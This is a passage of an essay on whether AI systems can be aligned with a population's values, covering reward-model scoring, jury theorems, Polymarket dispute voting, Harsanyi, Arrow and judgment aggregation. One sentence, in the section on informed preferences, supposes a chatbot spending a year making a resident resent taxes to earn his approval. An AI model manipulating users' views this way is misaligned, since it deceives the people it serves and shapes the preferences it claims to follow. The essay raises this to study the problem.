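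The scores used in training cannot represent this difficulty. If raters choose each country half the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same score. A slightly better version of one country, say with an extra $100 a year, should then score higher than the other. But the woman who couldn't choose before may still be unable to choose with the extra $100. Any single scale will then misdescribe her preferences, however many comparisons she makes.

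Even a clear preference may be the wrong kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most saying yes. Their answers may be good evidence of what they would immediately enjoy, but they don't show that users would think the model should do this after considering the law and the writers.

A defender of preferences could instead ask users what they would want after taking everything into account. This would help with the short stories. It would also partly answer the complaint about missing reasons, because a reward model is trained on the answers that raters compare and can learn which features they tend to favour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that language models seem to learn much of the meaning of words such as "helpful" from text. They also accept that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks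 such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are usually willing to make trade-offs.

Another reply is to aim for what people would prefer if they were better informed. If the homeowner opposes the levy only because she thinks it costs $1,200, an assistant can reasonably set aside her opposition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, since people's values can change without their becoming better or worse informed. The system itself may also cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects them or shapes what they want. For example, a chatbot could spend a year making a resident resent taxes, then earn his approval by opposing the levy.

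Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected would help negotiate. They think developers already do something like this when they ask raters to judge quality. *Position* (2026), which opposes aligning AI with aggregated preferences, similarly proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and competence, based on what people aspire to when they reflect. Both proposals make the rater's task clearer, since "Is this accurate?" is a better question than "Do you like this?" But someone still has to choose the standards, and people who disagree about the levy may also disagree about whether a good assistant should recommend a vote at all.

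### If moral claims can be true

The gap between facts and values would matter less if values were also a matter of fact. Moral cognitivists hold that a claim such as "the town ought to keep its evening buses" expresses a belief, which can be true or false. If some of these beliefs are true and people have some ability to tell which, a large group may judge them better than one person.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed why in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem covers a choice between two options by majority vote, and makes simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. Suppose each of n judges is right with probability p, and that one judge's error makes another's no more or less likely. For an odd number of judges, the chance that the majority is right is

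sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k judges are right. If each is right 60% of the time, three judges reach a correct majority 65% of the time, 11 judges 75% of the time, and 101 judges about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Adding judges makes a slightly reliable group very reliable and a slightly unreliable group almost always wrong.

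Both assumptions are hard to defend for moral questions. Independence fails when judges share a source of error, such as a newspaper or an upbringing. Suppose the shared influence is sound on 80% of questions, where each judge is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 judges is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if they were independent, and increasing their number to a million would not help.

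This fits the conclusion of Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, that larger groups are more reliable but that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified assumptions. They also see a tension between assuming that voters are competent and assuming that they judge independently. Townspeople who discuss the levy may each understand it better, but they are then more likely to make the same mistakes.

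In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. In 1971, they voted in favour by about the same margin. If there is a truth about whether women should have had the vote, and it didn't change in those twelve years, one of these majorities was wrong. With hundreds of thousands of independent voters, each right even 51% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. So in at least one of the referendums, the voters must have been less likely to be right than that, not independent, or both. Women, who had the most direct knowledge of the harm of being excluded, also had no vote in either referendum.

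Moral competence is hard to measure because the answer key would itself be a set of moral judgments, whereas a weather service can compare its forecasts with the weather. Indirect tests can suggest bias. If the rater supports the levy when told that she rents but opposes it when told that she owns, and the same people gain and lose overall in both cases, self-interest is probably affecting her judgment. But passing such tests doesn't show that she is right more than half the time. We can reasonably trust almost anyone to judge that torturing people for fun is wrong, but a question that easy needs only one judge.

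### If moral claims express attitudes

A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that a person who calls stealing wrong expresses disapproval and states no fact about stealing. Philosophers call later versions of this view expressivism. On Ayer's version, the 101 judges can be neither right nor wrong about whether the town ought to keep its buses, so Condorcet's formula doesn't apply, because p, each judge's chance of being right, has no value.

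An expressivist can still use large numbers of judgments to estimate how common an attitude is. If 61 of 101 randomly chosen residents approve of the levy, the share in the whole town is probably within about ten percentage points of 60%, and a larger sample would narrow the range. This doesn't show that the residents who don't approve have made a mistake.

Some expressivists, notably Simon Blackburn, think that people can still properly call moral claims true. A person who calls it true that cruelty is wrong is endorsing the disapproval of cruelty. She can also say that most judges are right about the levy, and enter 60% in Condorcet's formula, but she is then relying on her own attitude to the levy. An opponent with the opposite attitude can enter 40% and conclude from the same votes that the majority is almost certainly wrong.

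Cognitivists believe that one of these numbers is closer to the truth, but in practice they have no independent way to find out which, and they must also rely on their moral views to judge who is competent. The jury theorem therefore gives a developer good reason to poll many raters about the traffic figure, but it gives him reason to trust the majority on whether the levy is fair only if he already trusts the individual raters.

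### Jurors paid to vote with the majority

On Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, a reward can turn a question of fact into a forecast of how others will vote. When bettors disagree about who won a bet, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters stake tokens, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their stake to voters on the winning side, according to The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket*.

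In 2025, Polymarket offered a bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He went to a NATO summit on 24 June in what many media outlets called a suit. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market*, UMA first ruled that it counted, but token holders challenged the ruling and it was reversed. "Yes" got about 7%, 6% and 5% of the votes in three successive disputes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market closed as "No" on 8 July, after $242 million in trading. That figure counts a dollar again each time it changes hands, so bettors had much less at stake at the end.

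Suppose a token holder is 80% sure that the outfit was a suit, but 90% sure that the majority will say it wasn't. If voting with the majority earns $50 and voting against it costs $50, she expects to gain $40 by voting no and to lose $40 by voting yes. Her own opinion of the outfit doesn't affect either amount.

She also had an obvious basis for her forecast. UMA voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet*. Some voters may have followed that ruling for consistency, some may have followed it because they expected everyone else to, and others may have sincerely thought the jacket wasn't a suit. A vote of 93% against "Yes" fits all these explanations. In an interview carried by Cryptonewz (2025), one trader, RememberAmalek, admitted to betting on how UMA would rule and not on the underlying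 facts.

Like other schemes that pay for agreement, this one works when each voter expects the others to see the truth. Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, which suggests that most are clear enough to settle without one. The scheme has to work on the rest, where the truth is least obvious.

More evidence about the event wouldn't help resolve some of those disputes. In 2026, bettors disputed whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May. It had sold 32 bitcoin by then but announced the sale on 1 June, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). One side thought the date of the sale decided the bet, and the other thought someone had to confirm the sale before the deadline. The jurors had to decide what the question meant, much as a rater has to decide what "a good answer"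 means.

Jurors may also care which side wins. Wall Street Journal reporters linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts (*The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, Mint, 2026). Over a year, at least one voter had money on the result in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes.

That concentration makes a stake in the result more dangerous. In the example, voting yes costs the token holder about $80 compared with voting no. If her vote has one chance in 1,000 of deciding the result, a "Yes" result must be worth about $80,000 to her to make up for that loss. If it has one chance in 100, about $8,000 is enough. Crypto Valley Journal reports that in March 2025 a single actor used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way. The Defiant describes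 that contract as a bet on a minerals agreement that never existed.

A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that holders want the token to gain value and that a manipulated system would make it worthless. This gives holders as a group a reason to be honest, but it gives a small holder little reason, since her vote hardly affects the token's price. A large holder might make more from one bet than he loses on his tokens.

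A voter known as Scout, who admitted betting on disputes while voting on them, defended the practice to the Journal by saying that voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He may be right that bettors work harder, but they also have a reason to prefer the answer that pays them.

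## What it could mean for a population to have values

The third premise is that a population has values a system could match. People say that a town wants its evening buses or that the public disapproves of lying, but it isn't obvious what would make such a claim true when members of the group disagree.

Suppose the town's $120 levy would cost 1,000 households one point of welfare each and give 40 points each to 30 night-shift cleaners, who need the buses to keep their jobs. The gains add up to 1,200 points and the losses to 1,000, but the households outvote the cleaners by 33 to one. A chatbot that follows the town's values should recommend the levy if those values mean total welfare, and oppose it if they mean what the majority wants. The town's values might also be principles that people with different outlooks can all accept, attitudes the town holds as a group, or whatever a fair procedure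 yields.

### Rousseau's two wills

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described an early form of this problem in *The Social Contract* (1762). He wrote that the will of all is "no more than a sum of particular wills" (Standard Ebooks, English translation), while the general will concerns only the common interest. A householder who votes against the levy to save $120 contributes to the will of all. To help find the general will, she would have to ask what is good for the town.

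Rousseau therefore thought that an assembly should ask citizens whether a law conforms to the general will, not whether they approve of it. A citizen who loses the vote learns that she was mistaken about the general will. Rousseau expected the private interests of well-informed citizens to cancel out if they voted without conferring. The jury theorem similarly relies on independent errors. He warned that if people voted in factions, there would be only as many votes as factions.

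In the town, private interests don't cancel. If everyone votes selfishly, the count is 1,000 to 30 against the levy, and the 970 votes left after subtraction still reflect the householders' private interest. Rousseau conceded that his method works only while the majority retains the qualities of the general will. No one can tell from the count whether the majority still has them, because a selfish vote against the levy looks the same as a public-spirited one.

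### Adding up welfare

The economist John Harsanyi tried to show that anyone who accepts a few modest assumptions must rank options for society by a weighted sum. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, works with lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known chances. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility. She can rank any two lotteries, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Very small changes in the chances don't reverse her strict preferences. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
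2. Society's ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.

The first premise makes it possible to give each outcome a number, its utility, so that a person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. The second does the same for society. Harsanyi's conclusion is that society's utility W, apart from a constant, must be

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

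where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n people and a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights. If society also sides with anyone who can gain at nobody's expense, all the weights are positive.

A case with two people shows where the sum comes from. One outcome gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, another gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and a third gives each of them ½. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the third outcome and a coin flip between the other two. By the third premise, society must be indifferent too. By the second premise, society's utility for the equal outcome must then be the average of its utilities for the two unequal ones, with nothing added for equality.

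Someone who cares about equality may therefore reject the third premise, since the coin flip always leaves Ann or Ben with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If society is indifferent between giving a prize to Ann and giving it to Ben, the axioms require society to be indifferent between giving Ann the prize outright and tossing a coin for it. But many people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

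The theorem doesn't determine the weights either. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online essay, compares the result to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count for more. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by asking what a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. He concluded that she would maximise average utility.

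To do so, she would have to compare a cleaner's loss with a householder's. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* acknowledges that many modern economists reject such comparisons but defends them, partly by using a unit from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. The 40 points in the example could then mean 40 noticeable steps, though nobody has an easy way to count them.

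Amartya Sen and, later, John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure welfare. The utilities describe how people rank gambles, and those rankings can also reflect caution. Suppose everyone ranks gambles by the average square root of her welfare. One policy gives two people 81 and 9 points of welfare, and another gives them 49 and 36. The first policy produces more total welfare, 90 points against 85. But its square roots add up to 12, against 13 for the second, so the second policy scores higher under Harsanyi's formula with equal weights.

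A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the risks a person will take are the best evidence of how much the outcomes matter to her, and that welfare has no other scale. This is a reasonable way to define welfare, but the claim that society should maximise total welfare then depends on this definition as well as on Harsanyi's theorem.

Even with a perfect scale, adding up welfare gives results that are hard to accept. If the town had 20 cleaners instead of 30, the levy would add 800 points of welfare and take away 1,000. Total welfare would then be higher if the town let 20 people lose their jobs to save everyone else $120.

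### Majorities on connected questions

Majority voting doesn't require a common scale for comparing people's gains and losses. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only way to decide between two options that satisfies a few attractive conditions. List and Pettit (2004) restate this result in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The rule must handle every combination of votes, give everyone's vote equal weight and treat both options alike. May's version also requires that a voter who switches to an option never hurts its chances, and breaks any tie in its favour. May's theorem gives the town a good reason to vote on the levy, although the vote ignores how much the cleaners stand to lose.

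A population also has views on many connected questions, and its majorities may contradict one another. List and Pettit (2002), in an earlier paper with the same main title, use the example of a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and not otherwise:

| | P: the contract was valid | Q: he broke it | P and Q: he is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
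| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P and accepts Q while rejecting "P and Q". Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts, and Pettit named its general form the discursive dilemma.

In another of their examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for it only if they believe that the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the guard even though two of the three accept each claim.

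Adding more people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60% of a million raters think a chatbot's answer is accurate, 60% think it is harmless, and their views on the two questions are unrelated. Only about 36% will think it is both, so the majority view on each question contradicts the majority view on the two combined. This contradiction may or may not occur with three raters, but it is almost certain with a million.

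List and Pettit's impossibility theorem extends this problem beyond majority voting. They look for a rule that turns individual judgments into group judgments and meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that rational people could hold.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

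They also want the group's judgments to be as rational as each member's. For each claim, the group must accept either it or its negation, but not both, and it must accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts. No rule can meet all these requirements for any group of two or more people if the claims being judged include P, Q and "P and Q".

The three judges show why. P, Q and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat all three alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "P and Q", because it has rejected "not both P and Q". But "P and Q" implies P, which it has rejected.

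Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, and List and Pettit call it demanding. Later theorems use weaker conditions. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) presents the theorem that specialists now regard as canonical. It lets a group use different rules for different questions, but still requires that the verdict on each question depend only on the votes on that question, and that the group accept whatever everyone accepts. If the questions are linked closely enough by logic, the only rule that meets these conditions is to adopt one person's judgments on everything.

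The court's questions aren't linked closely enough for that. The court could accept P, Q or "P and Q" only when every judge does, and otherwise accept the negation. Its rulings would never contradict each other, but in the example a single judge would overrule the other two on P, and the same would happen on Q.

Groups can also avoid contradictions by giving up one of the other requirements. If people can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each claim are all on one side of its opponents, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its views are as consistent as hers. Discussion may bring a committee closer to this pattern, but a chatbot's users around the world are unlikely to reach it. Alternatively, one person or a small board can settle the contradictions, as company directors do. A developer who writes the guidelines that raters must follow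 has a similar power.

List and Pettit also consider letting the group withhold judgment on a claim unless a very large majority agrees. With k connected questions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the group to agree rules out contradictions. The threshold is more than two-thirds for the court's three questions and more than 90% for ten. In the example with a million raters, no verdict would have more than two-thirds support, so the developer would learn nothing about whether the answer was accurate, harmless or both.

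Perhaps the most practical solution is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion from them. The court would then find the defendant liable, and the employees would buy the guard. However, people may disagree about which claims are the premises. One rater might judge an answer acceptable because it is accurate and harmless, while another might start out sure that it is unacceptable and conclude that it can't be harmless.

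### Attitudes that belong to the group

If the employees bind themselves to voting on each premise, their company will hold a view that every one of them rejects. List and Pettit see this as a reason to take group attitudes seriously. Their example is a political party that promises in January to lower taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If it wants people to trust its programme, it has to consider its earlier promises as well as what its members now prefer.

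The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed to believing it as a body, even if some privately disagree. On her account, a member who contradicts the group's view without warning gives the others a reason to complain.

This account fits a party, a court or a company. The town could have such attitudes through its council, which might have promised years ago that nobody would need a car to keep a job. A million users who have never met have made no promises to one another, so on this account they may have no shared values for a chatbot to match. A developer could try to organise them, but would then be helping to create the values the chatbot is supposed to follow.

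### When unanimity conflicts with liberty

If everyone prefers one option to another, majority voting ranks it higher, and so does a sum of everyone's welfare in which each person has a positive weight. Economists call this the Pareto principle. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that the principle can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom, although it seems almost impossible to reject.

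His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

Suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book or nobody does. The prude would rather leave it unread, so "nobody" beats "the prude reads it". The neighbour wants to read it, so "the neighbour reads it" beats "nobody". Both men would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so "the prude reads it" beats "the neighbour reads it", and every outcome loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such cycles if it accepts every set of preferences, follows unanimous preferences, and gives at least two people the final say over at least one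 choice each.

A chatbot developer could face the same problem with a setting for frank answers about sex. If two users had these men's preferences, following their unanimous wish could mean giving frank answers only to the user who doesn't want them.

Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham replied that liberalism doesn't protect a choice that affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) called the resulting principle an "empty box", because it protects a person's choice only when nobody objects. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. For example, the prude might agree to read the book if his neighbour promised not to. Both would prefer this to the neighbour reading it, but someone would have to check that the prude actually read the book.

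Another option is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. Harsanyi later excluded malice and envy from his sum. But ignoring all preferences about other people would exclude too much, including the vote of a householder who supports the levy for the cleaners' sake. To decide which preferences to ignore, a developer needs some idea of what people are entitled to decide for themselves, which he can't get by counting preferences.

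### Principles that different people can accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls thought that people in a free society would never agree on religion or on what makes a life good, but that they might still accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Christian may support freedom of conscience because faith can't be forced, and an atheist because governments are bad judges of religion. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus and distinguished it from a truce, which people keep only while they are too weak to win.

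The levy shows how little such a consensus may cover. A libertarian may think that taxing people for buses is theft, whatever the cleaners would lose. He and the cleaners might still agree that the town should settle the matter by a vote, and that a chatbot should tell voters the true cost. Rawls meant his principles mainly for constitutional questions and basic justice, so he wouldn't have expected them to settle the rest.

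Rawls counted only outlooks that he considered reasonable, which meant, among other things, that their followers treated fellow citizens as free and equal. If every outlook could veto a principle, the Swiss men who voted against women's suffrage in 1959 could have kept equal political rights out of the consensus. Excluding the others makes it easier to find a consensus worth having, but someone has to judge first which outlooks are reasonable.

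### Whatever a fair procedure yields

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied similar ideas to AI in a 2020 article for the company. He warned that the preferences people reveal by their choices may be malicious or based on false information. People who live with poverty or discrimination may also have lowered their hopes to avoid disappointment. A cleaner who has never had an evening bus, for example, might say she doesn't mind the walk. Gabriel recommended instead aligning AI with fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs.

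Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) argues that AI should follow the principles that fair processes produce. It criticises two simpler goals, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because both give incomplete guidance when a system affects several parties. For example, an AI assistant drafting an eviction letter for a landlord may have to choose between helping him and avoiding harm to the tenant. Neither goal gives the tenant a reason to accept what the assistant does.

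This changes the third premise. The town no longer needs to have values before the process starts, because the process creates the standard that the chatbot should meet. But more than one procedure can be fair. The three judges in the contract case count equally whether they vote on the premises or on the verdict, yet the defendant is liable under one procedure and not liable under the other. The judges could choose the procedure before hearing the case, but they would need a way to make that choice too. Rousseau noticed the same regress when he wrote that majority rule depends on an agreement that was unanimous at least once.

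Equal votes may not be fair when some people have much more at stake. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on the philosopher John Broome's work, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. If the town drew lots in proportion to the total points on each side, the levy would have a 55% chance of passing (1,200 out of 2,200), compared with no chance under majority rule with selfish voters. But the town would again face the problem of measuring people's welfare.

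Suppose the town avoids all these problems, and a well-run assembly still votes to scrap the buses. A committed proceduralist has to accept the result, even though the cleaners lose their jobs. If the members conclude from the job losses that the procedure must have been unfair, they are relying on a standard other than procedure.

### What each account asks of a mechanism

Nobody in the town benefits from a chatbot that gives false bus times, so under all five accounts it should give accurate ones. The accounts can lead to different answers about the levy, so an instruction to follow the town's values is incomplete until someone chooses an account. That choice also determines what a mechanism has to collect.

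To maximise total welfare, a mechanism must learn how much each option matters to each person on a common scale. Pairwise comparisons don't record this, and if the developer asks people how strongly they feel, cleaners and householders both have a reason to exaggerate. Following the majority requires less information from each person, but the votes must come from the whole population or a good sample of it. The mechanism also needs a way to handle connected questions and, when there are more than two options, the limits Arrow's theorem places on combining rankings.

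A mechanism for finding an overlapping consensus must record who approves. If 70% of raters belong to one camp and 30% to the other, 70% approval could mean that seven in ten people in each camp approve, or that everyone in the larger camp does and nobody in the smaller one. The standard reward model treats both cases alike. It also can't show whether people would keep supporting a principle if their side became stronger, which is how Rawls distinguishes a consensus from a truce.

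A group that has attitudes of its own needs rules about who can make commitments on its behalf, which questions it settles first and how it can revise its views. The mechanism also has to keep a record of earlier decisions, since a new decision may conflict with an earlier commitment. Comparisons collected separately from strangers provide neither the rules nor the record.

A fair procedure has to let the people it affects take part, or at least represent them, and settle its rules before anyone knows whom they will favour. It also needs a way for people to challenge the result. An auditor checking whether a model is aligned in this sense would have to examine how the developer arrived at the model's principles and whether the model follows them. A survey showing that most users like the model wouldn't establish either.

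## Turning many judgments into one standard

The fourth premise is that some rule can derive the population's values from individual judgments. A rule can fail to do this even if every rater is honest and the raters are a perfect sample of the population. Most research tests whether rules find what the majority wants or what produces the most welfare. Pairwise comparisons can fail to identify either, for different reasons.

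### When majorities go in a circle

Suppose a chatbot can answer the resident's question about the bus levy in three ways. Answer A recommends voting for the levy, B sets out the costs and benefits without a recommendation, and C recommends voting against it. Ninety raters fall into three equal groups:

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who support the levy | A | B | C |
| 30 who lean against it but would rather have no advice | B | C | A |
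| 30 who oppose it and want definite advice | C | A | B |

Of 90 raters, 60 prefer answer A to B, 60 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. No answer beats every other in a head-to-head vote, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever answer the developer chooses, two-thirds of the raters prefer the same alternative to it.

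No set of scores can describe these raters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why, using a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that wins two-thirds of the time must score 0.69 points more than its rival. So A must score 0.69 more than B, and B 0.69 more than C, which puts A 1.39 points above C. But C must also score 0.69 more than A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which wrongly implies that the raters have no preferences among them.

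If all six possible rankings of three answers are equally common, a large group produces a cycle about 9% of the time, and the chance rises with the number of answers. Real opinions are less random, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Reward models can also hide cycles. A typical reward model converts each answer into a list of numerical features and computes a score from them. If the features don't distinguish B from C, the two get the same score and the cycle disappears. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's avoidable error is the sum of the loss from differences between answers that the features miss and the loss that arises because no scores fit the differences they capture. More detailed features reduce the first loss but can increase the second. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate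 level of detail. The experiments used real preferences and ready-made language encoders, but not the much larger reward models behind commercial chatbots.

### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule would not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof of this in 1951 and corrected it in 1963. His theorem covers rules that take a ranking of three or more options from each of two or more people, and return a single ranking for the group. The rankings may contain ties, but they must compare every pair of options and never go in a circle. Arrow showed that no such rule meets all four of these conditions:

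- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a ranking for every combination of individual rankings.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others want.

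Ranking answers by score never produces a cycle. If a developer collects every rater's complete ranking and fits scores to them, the resulting ranking must therefore break one of the conditions for some group of raters. The usual training method breaks independence.

The theorem constrains other designs less. It assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings of the options. A developer who knew how much each answer was worth to each person, on a common scale, could add up those values and meet natural versions of all the conditions. Majority voting also gives consistent results when people's opinions happen to line up from left to right. And a chatbot can choose an answer, or vary its answers at random, without a complete ranking of the possibilities.

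Arrow proved only that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, which may be rare. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) make a similar criticism of classical results in general, which typically address the worst case and ignore how real data are distributed. Arrow's theorem therefore leaves open whether a good method exists for the population that a developer actually has.

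### The voting rule inside a reward model

Reward models rank answers by the Borda rule under ideal conditions. An answer's Borda score is how often raters prefer it to another candidate drawn at random. The proof Halpern and colleagues present assumes that the developer knows exactly what share of raters prefers each answer in every pair, draws both answers in a comparison from the same pool, and can give each answer whatever score fits best.

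Consider what happens when the developer raises one answer's score slightly. The model now predicts that this answer will win more often. If it was predicting too few wins, the training loss falls, and if it was predicting too many, the loss rises. At the lowest possible loss, the predicted and actual wins of each answer y must balance:

average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = average over z of P(y beats z)

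Here z is the rival drawn at random, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is the Borda score. The left-hand side increases with r(y), and every answer faces the same pool of rivals, so an answer with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward. The equation is older than the Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who was working out how to rank players in a tournament.

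Now suppose there are 100 raters instead of 90. Sixty support the levy and rank A over B over C. The other 40 prefer no advice and rank B over C over A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each rival by 60 to 40. But B has the highest Borda score and so gets the highest reward. If C's reward is set at zero, the best fit gives A a reward of 1.24 and B 1.55. The reward model predicts that raters will choose A over B 42% of the time, although 60% of them choose A.

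The last stage of training enlarges this error. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model is set at β = 0.1, a lead of 0.31 points multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by about 21.

Independence fails here because of C. If the developer removed C from the comparisons, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and get the higher reward, although nobody had changed her mind about A or B. (The 60 could also bring this about by pretending to like B least.)

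A small change in how the developer prepares the data has the same effect. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects label each pair of answers with only the majority's choice before they train the reward model. This replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat head to head. In the example, A beats two rivals, B one and C none, so A wins. This step therefore decides whether the chatbot recommends the levy, though an engineer might regard it as cleaning up noisy data.

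### The broadly acceptable answer

Choosing B may not be a mistake, because nobody ranks B last, while 40 raters rank A last. Anyone who wants a chatbot to give answers that people with different outlooks can accept may think the Borda rule gets this case right.

A supporter of majority rule will reply that most raters compared A with B directly and chose A, and that B leads only because everyone prefers it to C, which has no bearing on whether B is better than A. Defenders of the Borda rule can answer that the 40 put two answers above A, so they may dislike it strongly, whereas the 60 put B immediately below A. But this is weak evidence, since it depends on which answers the developer happened to include.

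Halpern and colleagues repeat an old criticism of the Borda rule, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Blandness may be a virtue in advice on how to vote, but it is harder to defend on a question of fact. Suppose the resident asks what the levy will cost, and the possible answers are $120 (A, which is correct), "estimates vary" (B) and $1,200 (C). Sixty raters know the figure and rank A over B over C. The other 40 distrust the council and rank B over C over A. These are the same rankings as before, so the reward model again scores B highest, and the chatbot learns to be vague about a figure most of its raters knew.

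A developer who wants compromise on advice and accuracy on facts therefore has to separate the two kinds of question himself.

### What comparisons hide

If the developer wants to maximize total welfare, a majority vote can pick the wrong answer. Suppose each of the 60 gains one point of welfare when the chatbot gives answer A instead of B, and each of the 40 loses five. A wins the vote, but choosing it over B lowers total welfare by 140 points, because the gains come to 60 and the losses to 200.

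The Borda rule happens to choose the better answer here. But suppose that A instead gives the 60 five points each and takes one point from each of the 40. A now adds 260 points in total, yet the raters make the same choices as before, so the Borda rule still chooses B. Any rule that uses only these choices must give the same result in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

It helps that real raters are less predictable. Someone who barely prefers A to B will sometimes choose B, while someone who strongly prefers A will almost never do so, so the proportion of raters who choose A contains some information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much information in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They measure a rater's utility from each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that she chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with her own utilities replacing the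 shared scores and the difference between her utilities multiplied by a number s. The larger s is, the more closely her choices follow her utilities. At s = 4.6, which they use as an illustration, a rater picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one 99% of the time.

In the first version of the levy example, suppose the loss of five points spans the full length of the scale, so the gain of one point is 0.2. Each of the 60 then picks A only 71% of the time, and each of the 40 picks it 1% of the time. A gets 43% of the choices instead of 60%, and loses the vote. If people become less consistent as they care less, their mistakes partly make up for a vote's failure to record how much each person cares. If the 60 are quite sure of their slight preference, their choices no longer show that it is slight.

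### How much welfare a rule can lose

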